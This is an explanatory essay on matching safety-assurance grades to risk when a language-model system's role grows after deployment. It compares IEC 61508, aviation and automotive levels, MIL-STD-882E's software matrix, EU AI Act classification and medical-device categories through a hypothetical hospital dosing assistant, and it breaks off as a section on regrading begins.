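# Matching safety assurance to risk when an AI system's role grows after deployment

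## How safety engineering matches effort to consequence

Safety assurance means showing, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to injure people or destroy things of value. Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants, railways and cars must produce more rigorous evidence for the parts whose failure could cause more harm. This practice is called graded assurance. For example, the software that helps fly an airliner gets years of analysis and testing, while the software that plays films in the seat backs gets very little. Most industries express the requirement as a level, such as a safety integrity level, design assurance level or risk class, all of which can be called grades.

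A grade applies to a system's role, meaning what the system does in a particular setting, what depends on its output, and who or what can catch its errors. A pressure valve's role hardly changes over its life, but the role of software built on a large language model, a program that has learned to write text from huge amounts of it, can grow in an afternoon when somebody gives it a new instruction or connects it to another program. The role can also grow over months without any change to the software, as people get used to it and stop reading what it produces. Role drift is any such growth or change after engineers have set the grade. It leaves an organisation with safety evidence for a role the system no longer has.

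### Why engineers grade their effort

Analysis, testing and independent review cost money and need scarce specialists, so no organisation can give every component the treatment the most dangerous one needs. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a chapter for engineering students in Norway, compares the grade to the snow load a roof must carry, which depends on where in the country the house is. Designing every roof for the same snow load would either waste timber on the coast or let houses collapse inland.

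Regulators could in principle set a tolerable failure rate and let engineers choose how to meet it. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, does use failure rates. For a safety function that has to act no more than once a year on average, such as an emergency shutdown, the measure is the probability that it fails when called on. Suppose that probability is 0.005, or one failure in 200 demands. If a demand comes once a year, the dangerous event happens on average once in 200 years instead of once a year, so the function cuts the risk by a factor of 200.

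As Lundteigen points out, a figure like that is little help to a designer who has to arrange hardware, write software and choose development tools. It also leaves out some kinds of failure. The serious omission for software is the systematic fault, a mistake someone made in the specification, design or code. Every copy of the program contains the mistake, which can go unnoticed for years until particular conditions trigger it. A safety integrity level therefore includes required working methods as well as a number, and the methods get stricter as the level rises. For example, a team must follow set rules for development and testing at every level, but the rules must be highly effective only at the top level. There is no recommendation on computer-aided checking of the error-prone parts of a programming language at the two lower levels, but at the two upper levels a team that skips it has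 to explain why.

### From role to evidence

The schemes use different terms, but they all follow the same reasoning. Engineers start with the system's role, identify how it could go wrong, judge how severe the harm would be, and then assign a grade, which determines the evidence they must provide. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists the same sequence as steps, from hazard analysis through risk assessment, safety requirements and design to verification, maintenance and certification.

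*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers mostly from aviation, rail and car companies, explains that aviation developers define a system's main functions, then the functions below them, before they consider its architecture. For each function, they work out what would happen if it were lost, and the severity of that outcome helps determine the grade. Someone must therefore be able to list the functions before the product exists. Aircraft makers can do this, but it is much less clear whether the supplier of a general-purpose AI system (one built on a model that can serve many purposes, such as a chat assistant) can.

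A system can go wrong without breaking down. The car standard ISO 26262 covers failures of electrical and electronic parts and faults in their software. Delseny and colleagues report that experts revising it between 2016 and 2018 recognised that a function could violate a safety goal even with every part working, because the function itself was inadequate for the conditions it met. A separate standard on the safety of the intended function now covers such cases. A language model that proposes a wrong dose is usually one of them, since nothing in it has broken.

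Evidence has to support a definite safety claim, which is a statement that, in a stated use, a system will not cause a given harm or will cause it no more often than a stated rate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In *AI and Functional safety*, a presentation to industrial safety engineers, Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024) trace the name to the courtroom, because the developer argues the case as one would before a judge. The National Academies point to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which requires both evidence and reasoning for each claim. A safety case usually contains many claims, and the concept does not require equal proof for all of them.

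Three of the best-known schemes compare as follows.

| Scheme | Grades, from lowest to highest | What sets the grade | What a higher grade demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level (SIL), from IEC 61508 | Probability of failing when called on, for functions in low demand. SIL 1: 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. SIL 2: 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. SIL 3: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. SIL 4: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | How much risk reduction the function must supply, after a hazard and risk analysis | A lower failure probability, and stricter methods for hardware, software and procedures |
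| Design assurance level (DAL), in civil aviation | E, D, C, B, A | Severity of losing the function, from no safety effect to catastrophic, with allowance for protection in the system's architecture | A more disciplined development process, to limit errors that could affect the aircraft |
| Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from ISO 26262 | A, B, C, D. Below A is "QM", with no safety requirements | Severity of the harm, exposure to the situation, and how far people could still control it | Stricter integrity requirements for the safety goal in question |

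Functions that work continuously, or that must act once a year or more, have a different SIL measure based on how often they fail dangerously. SIL 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 requires fewer than one per 100 million hours. This measure would apply to an assistant used all day on a hospital ward.

None of these schemes grades by severity alone. The car scheme lowers the grade if a driver could still control the situation, and the aviation scheme lowers it if the architecture contains a second line of defence. Under IEC 61508, analysts first count the risk reduction that other safety measures provide, then assign the function whatever reduction is still needed. All three grades therefore depend partly on the system's surroundings, which can change while the system stays the same. Lundteigen stresses that a SIL belongs to a particular safety function,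 never to a whole system. A chat assistant with a great many uses could therefore have a great many functions to grade.

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) think that the use of an AI model makes no difference to how a system's safety integrity level (SIL) is set. They treat the AI system as a black box and have analysts look at what follows from a wrong output, whatever produced it. An assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it, while a nursing robot that gives out medicine surely needs one. Speech recognition has no general answer because the SIL depends on what people do with the result and whether a safe backup exists, so the same recogniser might need no SIL for taking dictation but a high one for operating a crane.

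It is hard to show that an AI system meets its assigned grade. Lundteigen writes that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI at all. Braband and Schäbe quote the relevant table, which lists AI only as "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4, in an entry about using it to correct faults in a control system. Lundteigen's own key to the standard defines "not recommended" as strong advice that a team may override if it can justify doing so, so Braband and Schäbe's reading looks closer to the text. On either reading, the practical obstacle is that developers specify a trained model largely through its data, and reviewers cannot go through its code as they would a conventional program's. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report from 2024, identifies some ways to address this, and committees are working to turn it into a formal standard.

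### Severity and control in the American military standard

The scheme that best fits the problem of growing roles comes from weapons procurement. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, has a separate method for software, which combines the severity of a possible accident with the software's degree of control over the hazard. The categories and matrix below come from the 2012 text, though an amended edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), has been current since September 2023.

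The Department of Defense adopted the method because the usual hardware method, which calculates risk from severity and probability, does not work for software. The probability that a single software function will fail is hard to determine, and historical data cannot supply it, since most software is specific to its application. The standard therefore uses the software's degree of control instead of probability.

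Severity has four categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of $10 million or more. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cause a loss of at least $1 million but less than $10 million. Less severe accidents are marginal if they could cause someone to miss at least a day of work, and negligible otherwise.

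Control has five categories:

1. Autonomous software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nobody and nothing has a predetermined way to detect an error and step in before the accident.
2. Semi-autonomous software also has control, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect the problem and intervene. The category includes displays on which an operator must act at once, where a software error would let the accident happen.
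3. Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, and several independent mechanisms guard against each hazardous condition. Software that supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions also belongs here, if it has the same redundancy around it.
4. Influential software produces safety-related information that an operator uses in making decisions, but avoiding an accident does not require the operator to act.
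5. Software with no safety impact neither controls anything dangerous nor supplies information that matters to safety.

Each combination of severity and control has a number, the software criticality index, on which 1 is the most demanding grade.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
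| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the minimum safety work a program must do. Index 5 requires no safety-specific work once safety engineers have judged that the software has no bearing on safety. Index 4 requires safety-specific tests. Index 3 requires those tests to be in-depth and adds analysis of the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code.

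The Department of Defense warns against reading the matrix as a risk table, although it looks like one. Each cell shows how thoroughly engineers must examine the software before they can judge what it contributes to the risk. Even index 1, the most demanding level, does not forbid anything. If a program leaves the index 1 work undone, its manager must record the software's contribution to risk as high, then either fund the work or submit the risk for formal acceptance. If the work is left undone at a lower level, the default contribution is serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. Missing evidence therefore counts as risk, which seems a sound rule for any graded scheme.

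*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the military standard for defining few specific measures for each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from the car industry. The software matrix also does not account for the number of people exposed. Because one death is already catastrophic, an assistant used on a single ward falls in the same cell as the same assistant used in a thousand hospitals. Still, unlike a scheme based on severity alone, the matrix gives a new grade when the software's power over the worst outcome grows but the outcome itself stays the same.

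### A hospital assistant in the matrix

Suppose a hospital buys an assistant built on a language model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in hospital and which drugs to continue. Later, someone changes the assistant's prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each task, so that it also suggests drug doses. Then the hospital connects a tool that lets it place medication orders. The model stays the same throughout, but clinicians eventually stop checking what it does.

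The worst outcome stays the same too. A wrong drug or dose can kill whether it reaches the patient through a letter or an order, so severity is catastrophic at each step and only the first column of the matrix applies. The Department of Defense wrote its categories for defence systems, and much of the wording concerns hardware, so applying them to a hospital takes some analogy and judgement.

While the assistant drafts letters, a doctor checks each draft against the patient's notes, corrects it and signs it. The software informs a person who decides, which is closest to the influential category, and the cell gives index 3. The hospital must therefore analyse the requirements and the architecture and carry out in-depth safety testing. It would be a mistake to treat the assistant as a typing aid with no safety impact, as a busy IT department might, because another doctor will prescribe from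 the letter. That placement would give index 5, which requires no safety work. A strict reader might instead place the assistant one row up, at index 2, which may be too cautious. The standard elsewhere reserves the phrase "safety-related" for marginal and negligible harm, so on a literal reading a letter that could contain a lethal dose belongs in the higher row.

Once the assistant is prompted to suggest doses, it supplies safety-critical information for a critical decision. Suppose a doctor has to approve each suggestion, a pharmacist reviews it separately, and the prescribing software blocks any dose above a fixed limit. Because these mechanisms are independent, the redundant fault-tolerant category fits and the index is 2. The hospital must now also analyze the detailed design. If the hospital has only an instruction telling doctors to be careful, the category does not fit. The assistant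 is then nearer to semi-autonomous, and the index is already 1. In the Department of Defense's order of preference for reducing risk, procedures and training come last, after design changes, engineered safeguards and warning devices. Programs should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic and critical hazards.

With the ordering tool, the assistant acts. The software is semi-autonomous if a pharmacist still has time to stop an order before a nurse gives the drug, and autonomous if nobody does. Both categories have a 1 in the catastrophic column, so they require the same work, and the hospital must add an analysis of the code.

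So the index goes from 3 to 2 to 1 even though neither the worst outcome nor the model changes. The last demand is also the hardest to meet. Delseny and colleagues note that data essentially determine the behaviour of a learned algorithm, whereas instructions do so for a classical one. Engineers could therefore read every line of the program that runs the hospital's model and learn little about which doses it will propose.

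The same growth would show up under other schemes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's scheme, as Myklebust and colleagues summarise it, distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that collaborates with them and AI that operates autonomously, and the assistant moves along that scale too. By Braband and Schäbe's rule of thumb, the letter-writer would normally need no SIL, since a doctor can always override it, but the system that orders medicine would need one. Their rule is more lenient about the letters than the American matrix because it gives more credit to the doctor's ability to override. How much credit that ability deserves becomes a pressing question at the assistant's fourth step, when clinicians can still override it but have stopped checking what it does.

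### Four routes by which a role grows

The assistant's history includes three of the routes by which a role can drift, and a small addition to the story gives the fourth.

A new prompt changes the AI system's task. Writing one requires no programming, and a staff member may do it in a few minutes without thinking of it as a change to a safety-relevant system.

A new tool changes what the model can do with its output. Before the hospital connected the ordering tool, the model could only display a wrong dose on a screen, and the error could hurt someone only if a person acted on it.

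Links to other systems change what happens to the assistant's output. Suppose the regional health service installs a program that reads discharge letters and updates patients' repeat prescriptions. The assistant still only drafts letters, and the hospital's staff may not know about the new program, but a drafting error that the signing doctor misses now goes directly into a prescription. In a similar situation, when older software becomes part of a larger set of interacting systems, the Department of Defense says engineers should evaluate the software's control category again.

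As people come to rely on an AI system, they gradually stop making the checks that justified its grade, even though its prompt, tools and connections stay the same. No one decides to drop these checks, and their loss may not appear in any record of software changes.

Safety engineers already expect these routes. After a military system enters service, the program office must consider changes in its interfaces, users, hardware, software and missions, which cover most of them. Language models are unusual in how easily such changes can be made and how many people can make them.

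### Can anyone fix the criticality of a claim before use?

The matrix grades software functions, but the same reasoning applies to a single safety claim. One such claim might be that the assistant will state a dangerously high dose no more than once in 10,000 letters or orders. While a doctor, a pharmacist and a dose limit can each stop a dangerous dose from reaching the patient, patients will probably be safe even if the claim is somewhat wrong. When the assistant places orders that nobody reads, patients' safety depends almost entirely on the claim being true. The claim's criticality has increased, though its wording is the same and it may be just as true as before. Criticality is how much harm would follow if the claim were false, given what else would prevent that harm.

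Criticality in this sense combines the same two factors as a cell in the military matrix. The first is severity, and a supplier can use pharmacology to work out in advance how severe a wrong dose would be. The second depends on the hospital's prompts, tools, connections and habits, most of which the supplier does not control and some of which do not exist yet when the product goes on sale. The central question is therefore whether anyone can determine the criticality of a safety claim before use, and if not, what should replace a grade set once at the start.

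People who work on the problem have proposed four approaches. The first fixes the grade in advance, based on the purpose the supplier declares or the uses it could reasonably foresee. The second treats the grade as valid only for the version, purpose and setting that assessors examined, and requires them to grade the system again when any of these changes. The third restricts the system's role by design so that it cannot outgrow its grade. For example, engineers can add a guard, a separate and simpler component that checks or limits the model's output before it can do harm. The fourth replaces the single grade with a required level of confidence for each claim, based on how much harm would follow if that claim were false.

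## Fixing the grade in advance, by declared purpose or by foreseeable use

A supplier can grade an AI system before selling it by the purpose it declares in the manual, sales material and technical file, or by every use a sensible person could foresee, intended or not. Product law has mostly relied on the declared purpose. The European Union's AI Act does too, although the European Commission, the EU's executive body, now proposes to interpret the Act as covering foreseeable use for general-purpose systems. Some developers of very capable models assign grades before anyone has named a use.

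### Declared purpose in the AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Its most important class for safety assurance is "high-risk". The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. IEC 61508 has graded levels, but the Act does not divide its high-risk class into any, so much depends on whether a system is classed as high-risk.

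The EU AI Act's risk classification starts from a system's intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the classification rules, lists two ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers AI systems that are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of them, if the product needs a conformity assessment by an independent body. The second covers uses listed in Annex III, which span eight areas including education, employment, essential services and law enforcement.

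For the listed uses, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of classification. The provider must classify the system before it goes on sale, and it can be high-risk before anybody has used it.

Article 3(13) defines foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The European Commission points out in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) that such misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Misuse therefore cannot by itself make a system high-risk, even if everyone expects it. It matters only once a system is classified as high-risk, when Article 9 requires the provider to assess the risks of foreseeable misuse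 along with those of intended use. Suppliers of low-risk products that customers are likely to use for high-risk work have no such duty, though they may have the most to learn from such an assessment.

The Commission also refuses to lower a system's risk class because a human is involved. A reviewer does not change the system's purpose or the area it works in, and the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The schemes for cars and weapons do lower the class when a human is involved. The European rule is therefore more robust to one kind of role drift. If clinicians stop checking an assistant's output, a grade that relied on their checks becomes outdated, but the European grade is unaffected because it never counted them. The drawback is that duties are somewhat less proportionate to risk, since a closely supervised system and an unsupervised one can carry the same duties.

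Human involvement comes back in through the exemptions. Under Article 6(3), a provider can take a system with a listed use out of the high-risk class if the system is intended to do any one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
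- prepare for an assessment that falls under one of the listed uses.

A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, can never use these exemptions. The provider judges whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasoning and register the system. The European Commission favours a narrow reading of the conditions. For example, sorting university applications by the level of study applied for is a narrow procedural task, but scoring material or labelling it as more or less useful to the person deciding is not, because that involves a value judgement.

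An exemption can become outdated, as a military grade can. A university might exempt a program that summarises applications because it only prepares the file and staff read the originals. If staff later decide from the summaries alone, the program shapes who gets in, although its declared purpose has not changed. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), interprets the Commission's guidance on recruitment tools as a test of the system's actual role in practice, regardless of how its supplier describes it. That reading is hard to reconcile with classifying by intended purpose alone, because the provider must classify the system before it is used.

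The Commission handles linked systems better, at least when someone plans the link. If several AI systems jointly influence a decision about a person, it treats them as one system, so a provider cannot escape the high-risk class by dividing the work among modules that would each be exempt. It applies the same principle to AI agents that act in linked steps towards a high-risk purpose. A link that an unrelated party adds later is harder to handle, because the original supplier may not have foreseen it. The supplier of a letter-writing assistant, for example, has no reason to mention in its declared purpose a regional prescribing program that does not exist yet.

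### A test of consequences for safety components

The rules for regulated products also include a test that does not depend on the supplier's intention. A component is a safety component if it performs a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, but the system is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. A system that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

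The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the definition in July 2026. It explicitly tied the safety-function test to intended purpose and excluded systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience and efficiency, but kept the test based on failure.

An engineer can apply the failure test to a boiler by examining its burner, flue and gas supply to work out what a wrong command would do. A supplier that sells a language model on its own classifies it before a customer connects it to a product, so the supplier has no equivalent equipment to examine.

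The supplier's description of the hospital assistant therefore determines whether it counts as high-risk. Annex III does not list drug dosing, so the assistant would qualify as high-risk through its status as a medical device. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that provides information for treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and those classes need an assessment by an independent body. If the supplier sells the assistant to suggest doses, it therefore falls under the high-risk rules. If the supplier sells the same model to draft letters from a doctor's notes, it may be outside both sets of rules.

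### Intended use and the medical-device matrix

American law on medical devices rests on a similar idea. A product counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, defines intended use as the objective intent of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. It can infer that intent from their claims, the product's design and the way they distribute it. But since 2021 its rules have made clear that a company does not intend a new use merely because it knows that clinicians have adopted one. A supplier can therefore know that its product's role is growing and still keep the old classification, provided that it does nothing to encourage the growth.

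Congress added a further test of intention in 2016, when it excluded some clinical decision-support software from the definition of a device. Among other conditions, the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations. An assistant that displays its reasons and sources beside a suggested dose might qualify. If busy doctors stop reading the explanations, they do rely primarily on the recommendations, even if the supplier sincerely intended otherwise.

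The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published a four-category scale for medical software in 2014 in *"Software as a Medical Device": Possible Framework for Risk Categorization and Corresponding Considerations*. The category depends on how serious the patient's condition is and how significant the software's information is. Category IV software has the greatest impact on patients and category I the least.

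| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or other serious deterioration. Software counts as treating or diagnosing when someone, or another device, will use its output to act immediately or soon. It counts as driving clinical management when it guides the next treatment or test, or helps clinicians use a medicine safely. It counts as informing when it gathers facts or sets out options without triggering any action soon.

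The hospital assistant serves every ward, so some of its patients will be in a critical condition. The Forum assigns software for several situations to the highest category its maker's description covers, which puts the assistant in the top row, for critical conditions. Drafting discharge letters is closest to informing clinical management, which is category II, if software that drafts letters counts as a medical device at all. Suggesting doses drives clinical management, which moves the assistant to category III. Placing medication orders counts as treatment, which moves it to category IV.

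The progression resembles the assistant's rise through the American military matrix, but only the military matrix counts an independent pharmacist and a fixed dose limit as protection. The medical matrix also doesn't account for growing reliance on the assistant. If doctors begin to approve every suggested dose without reading it while the assistant is in category III, its output leads directly to treatment, which fits the description of category IV. The assistant nevertheless stays in category III, because the category depends on the maker's statement of what the software is for, and no one has changed that statement.

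### Why hold suppliers to what they declare?

The strongest reason to fix the grade in advance is legal certainty. A company can learn its obligations before it spends money on development, and an inspector can check the company's classification against existing documents. The list of uses in Annex III is exhaustive, so a provider does not have to guess whether a regulator will later find its product dangerous. The Commission can add uses, but only through a formal procedure.

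Grading by declared purpose also keeps the work in proportion to the risk. A developer might supply the same model to a hospital and to the publisher of a recipe app, and making the publisher produce clinical evidence would be wasteful. Some lawyers already think the Act overregulates high-risk systems. Raposo (2026) argues this in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, and also that the changes of 2026 were mostly cosmetic. Anyone who agrees will be reluctant to widen the high-risk class further.

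A change of use also raises the question of who should bear the duty. Under Article 25 of the Act, a hospital that gives a low-risk assistant a high-risk purpose can take on the obligations of a provider. This makes sense because the hospital chose the new use and knows its own wards, while the supplier may never hear about it. DLA Piper describes a strong version of this idea, in which the user of a general-purpose tool, rather than the supplier, defines its intended purpose.

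Medicine has long divided responsibility in a similar way. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, doses and groups of patients, but a doctor may usually prescribe it "off label", outside those limits, and is responsible for that decision. This freedom is valuable because children and people with rare diseases often need medicines that no company has tested on enough patients like them to win approval.

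It also does measurable harm. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) examined how American doctors used 160 common drugs in 2001. About 21% of the use was off label, and 73% of that had little or no scientific support. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale and colleagues, 2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec. After adjustment for other differences, the rate of adverse drug events was 44% higher for off-label use than for approved use. The excess came from off-label uses without strong evidence, and the researchers found no clear difference where the evidence was strong.

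That last result, the most useful one for AI, suggests that departing from a declared use is fairly safe when someone has good evidence for the new use, and risky when nobody does. A rule that moves the duty to the hospital can therefore work well if the hospital can gather the evidence and knows that it must.

Both conditions are open to doubt. A doctor who prescribes off label has a licence and years of training, and can look up what the regulator approved, whereas a member of staff who edits a prompt may have no clinical training and may never have heard of an intended purpose. Off-label prescriptions also leave a record, which is why Radley and colleagues could count them, but a hospital may keep no record that would let an outsider tell an AI system's new use from the old. The off-label comparison supports the principle that whoever changes the use should justify it, but gives less reason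 to expect that they will.

### Grading for every use that can be foreseen

The stated purpose of a drug or a ventilator greatly narrows the harms an assessor has to consider. The supplier of a chat assistant can truthfully declare that it helps people write, find information and complete tasks, but an assessor can infer almost nothing from this about the harm it could do. Suppliers also have a commercial motive to describe the product broadly in advertisements and narrowly in legal documents. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) found that general models readily gave device-like medical advice, so the stated purpose may not describe how a product is used even on its first day.

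Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, covers systems that the provider's materials present as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". If those materials do not consistently limit the system or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem its intended purpose to include high-risk uses, which makes the system high-risk. The rule applies particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable from what the system can do. The materials include instructions, technical documents, contracts, terms of service, usage policies and advertising.

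A disclaimer alone does not keep a system from being classed as high-risk. Suppose a supplier advertises an assistant for every office task, publishes a story about a customer who used it to shortlist job applicants, and adds a line to its terms of service forbidding employment decisions. Recruitment is a listed use and the overall presentation promotes it, so the assistant is high-risk under paragraph 12 despite the line in the terms. To avoid that classification, the supplier would have to describe the limits on use clearly, concretely and coherently in all its materials.

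Paragraph 12 is compatible with the rule that foreseeable misuse lies outside the intended purpose. In both cases the supplier can foresee the use and may prefer not to be responsible for it, but the two differ in whether the supplier has excluded that use. If it has clearly and consistently ruled out screening job applicants, a customer who uses the assistant for screening is misusing it. If it has sold the assistant for every purpose and ruled out nothing, the same customer is using it as intended. Paragraph 12 is therefore still a rule about declared purpose, but it reverses the default, so that high-risk uses the supplier doesn't mention are now included rather than left out.

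DLA Piper describes this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and warns that rebutting it "may set a high bar". Many suppliers promote their assistants for human resources, legal research and decisions in public administration, all of which overlap with uses listed in Annex III. They would have to change their marketing, accept the high-risk duties or persuade an authority that their exclusions are real.

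Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's guidelines may affect the hospital's use of AI for hiring more than its use for drug doses. The Commission presents the paragraph as a principle for both routes into the high-risk class, but on the product route a system must first fall under product legislation such as the Medical Device Regulation. The Commission also accepts that the AI Act does not extend that legislation to products it did not already cover. A general assistant could therefore become high-risk because recruiters can foreseeably use it, but whether foreseeable questions about drug doses make it high-risk still depends on how device law defines a medical purpose.

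The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so paragraph 12 could still change.

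### Would nearly everything be high-risk?

A capable chat assistant can rank job applicants, mark essays and assess creditworthiness. If the grade depends on every foreseeable use, nearly every such assistant belongs in the highest-risk class, including the many copies that only correct grammar. This defeats the purpose of grading, because it spreads a limited number of assessors across products that mostly do not need them.

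The evidence would also be hard to produce. An assessor can test a recruitment tool on realistic applications and compare its errors across groups of applicants, but a system that might be used for anything has no obvious set of test cases and no agreed acceptable error rate. The supplier would probably submit either general benchmarks, which are weak evidence about any one use, or a long list of excluded uses, which shifts the risk to customers without changing the product.

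Defenders of paragraph 12 can answer that suppliers do have a way to stay outside the high-risk class, and that it encourages safer products. For elections, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, the draft guidelines exclude general-purpose systems that offer sufficient safeguards against use to influence the electoral process. A supplier that wants to avoid the high-risk class therefore has a reason to make its product refuse certain tasks, which improves safety more than adding another clause to the terms of service. This argument is convincing where refusal is practical. It is less convincing where the task is hard to separate from ordinary use, as when a manager asks for a summary of six job applications and then asks which looks best.

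EU legislators have written one foreseeable-use test that avoids most of these difficulties. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 prohibits AI systems that produce sexual abuse material involving children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the rule if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. The provider also does so if the system's design or capabilities make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026.

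This works because the outcome is specific. A developer can try to produce the forbidden images, count the successes and add safeguards until the attempts fail. A similar test for drug doses could check whether an assistant foreseeably and repeatedly gives them and whether anything limits the danger. But a doctor may have a good reason to ask for a dose, so the rule would have to grade how reliable the answers are rather than require developers to prevent them, as the prohibition does with images. Each dangerous use would also need its own test, which again depends on someone thinking of the use beforehand.

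### When the European rules will apply

The high-risk rules have not started to apply. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The later date applies to a dose-suggesting assistant that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

The delay happened mainly because the technical standards were late. The standards matter in practice because a provider that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

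If a provider lawfully places a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's requirements apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Until then, the provider can keep selling new units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if their design doesn't change.

This rule fits physical products better than it fits language models. A manufacturer knows when it has redesigned a lift. But an assistant's role can grow when someone changes its prompt or when users stop reading its output, and neither is clearly a significant change in the design of the system.

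### Grading the model before anyone names a use

One could also grade the model by what it can do, without predicting its uses. The AI Act contains a version of this alongside its rules for systems. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, regardless of how the model is later used.

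AI companies use more direct measures in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reached High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI required adequate safeguards before it released a High or Critical model, and also during the development of a Critical one.

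In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its users. It treated the system as High for biological and chemical risk at release, without waiting to see how customers used it. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was applying the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI thus counted the uncertainty against the product, much as the Department of Defense counts missing software analysis as risk.

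Capability tiers have an advantage when roles drift, because the safeguards come with the model and a customer does not escape them by writing a new prompt. The supplier can also test for the capability directly, without guessing which of its many customers will misuse it.

But the tiers cover only catastrophes. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it tracked only biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. An assistant that gives one patient a fatal dose does far less harm than that. Even if the same error killed patients in many hospitals, it would fall outside those three areas, so a hospital could not use the model's tier to decide whether to let the assistant order medicine.

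Adding a medical tier would not easily fix this, because a model that knows more about pharmacology will probably make fewer dosing mistakes, whereas one that knows more about making weapons is more dangerous to release, other things being equal. A weaker model could therefore stay below every capability threshold and still be the worse choice for the ward, especially if its answers sound just as confident.

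## Grading again when the role changes

A hospital that buys an AI assistant to draft discharge letters knows what the assistant does, who reads the drafts and where the letters go, but not what the assistant will be doing in two years. Nobody has to predict that if the grade covers only the present role and certain events reopen it. Assessors examine one version of the assistant, used for one purpose in one setting, and compare every later change with that baseline.

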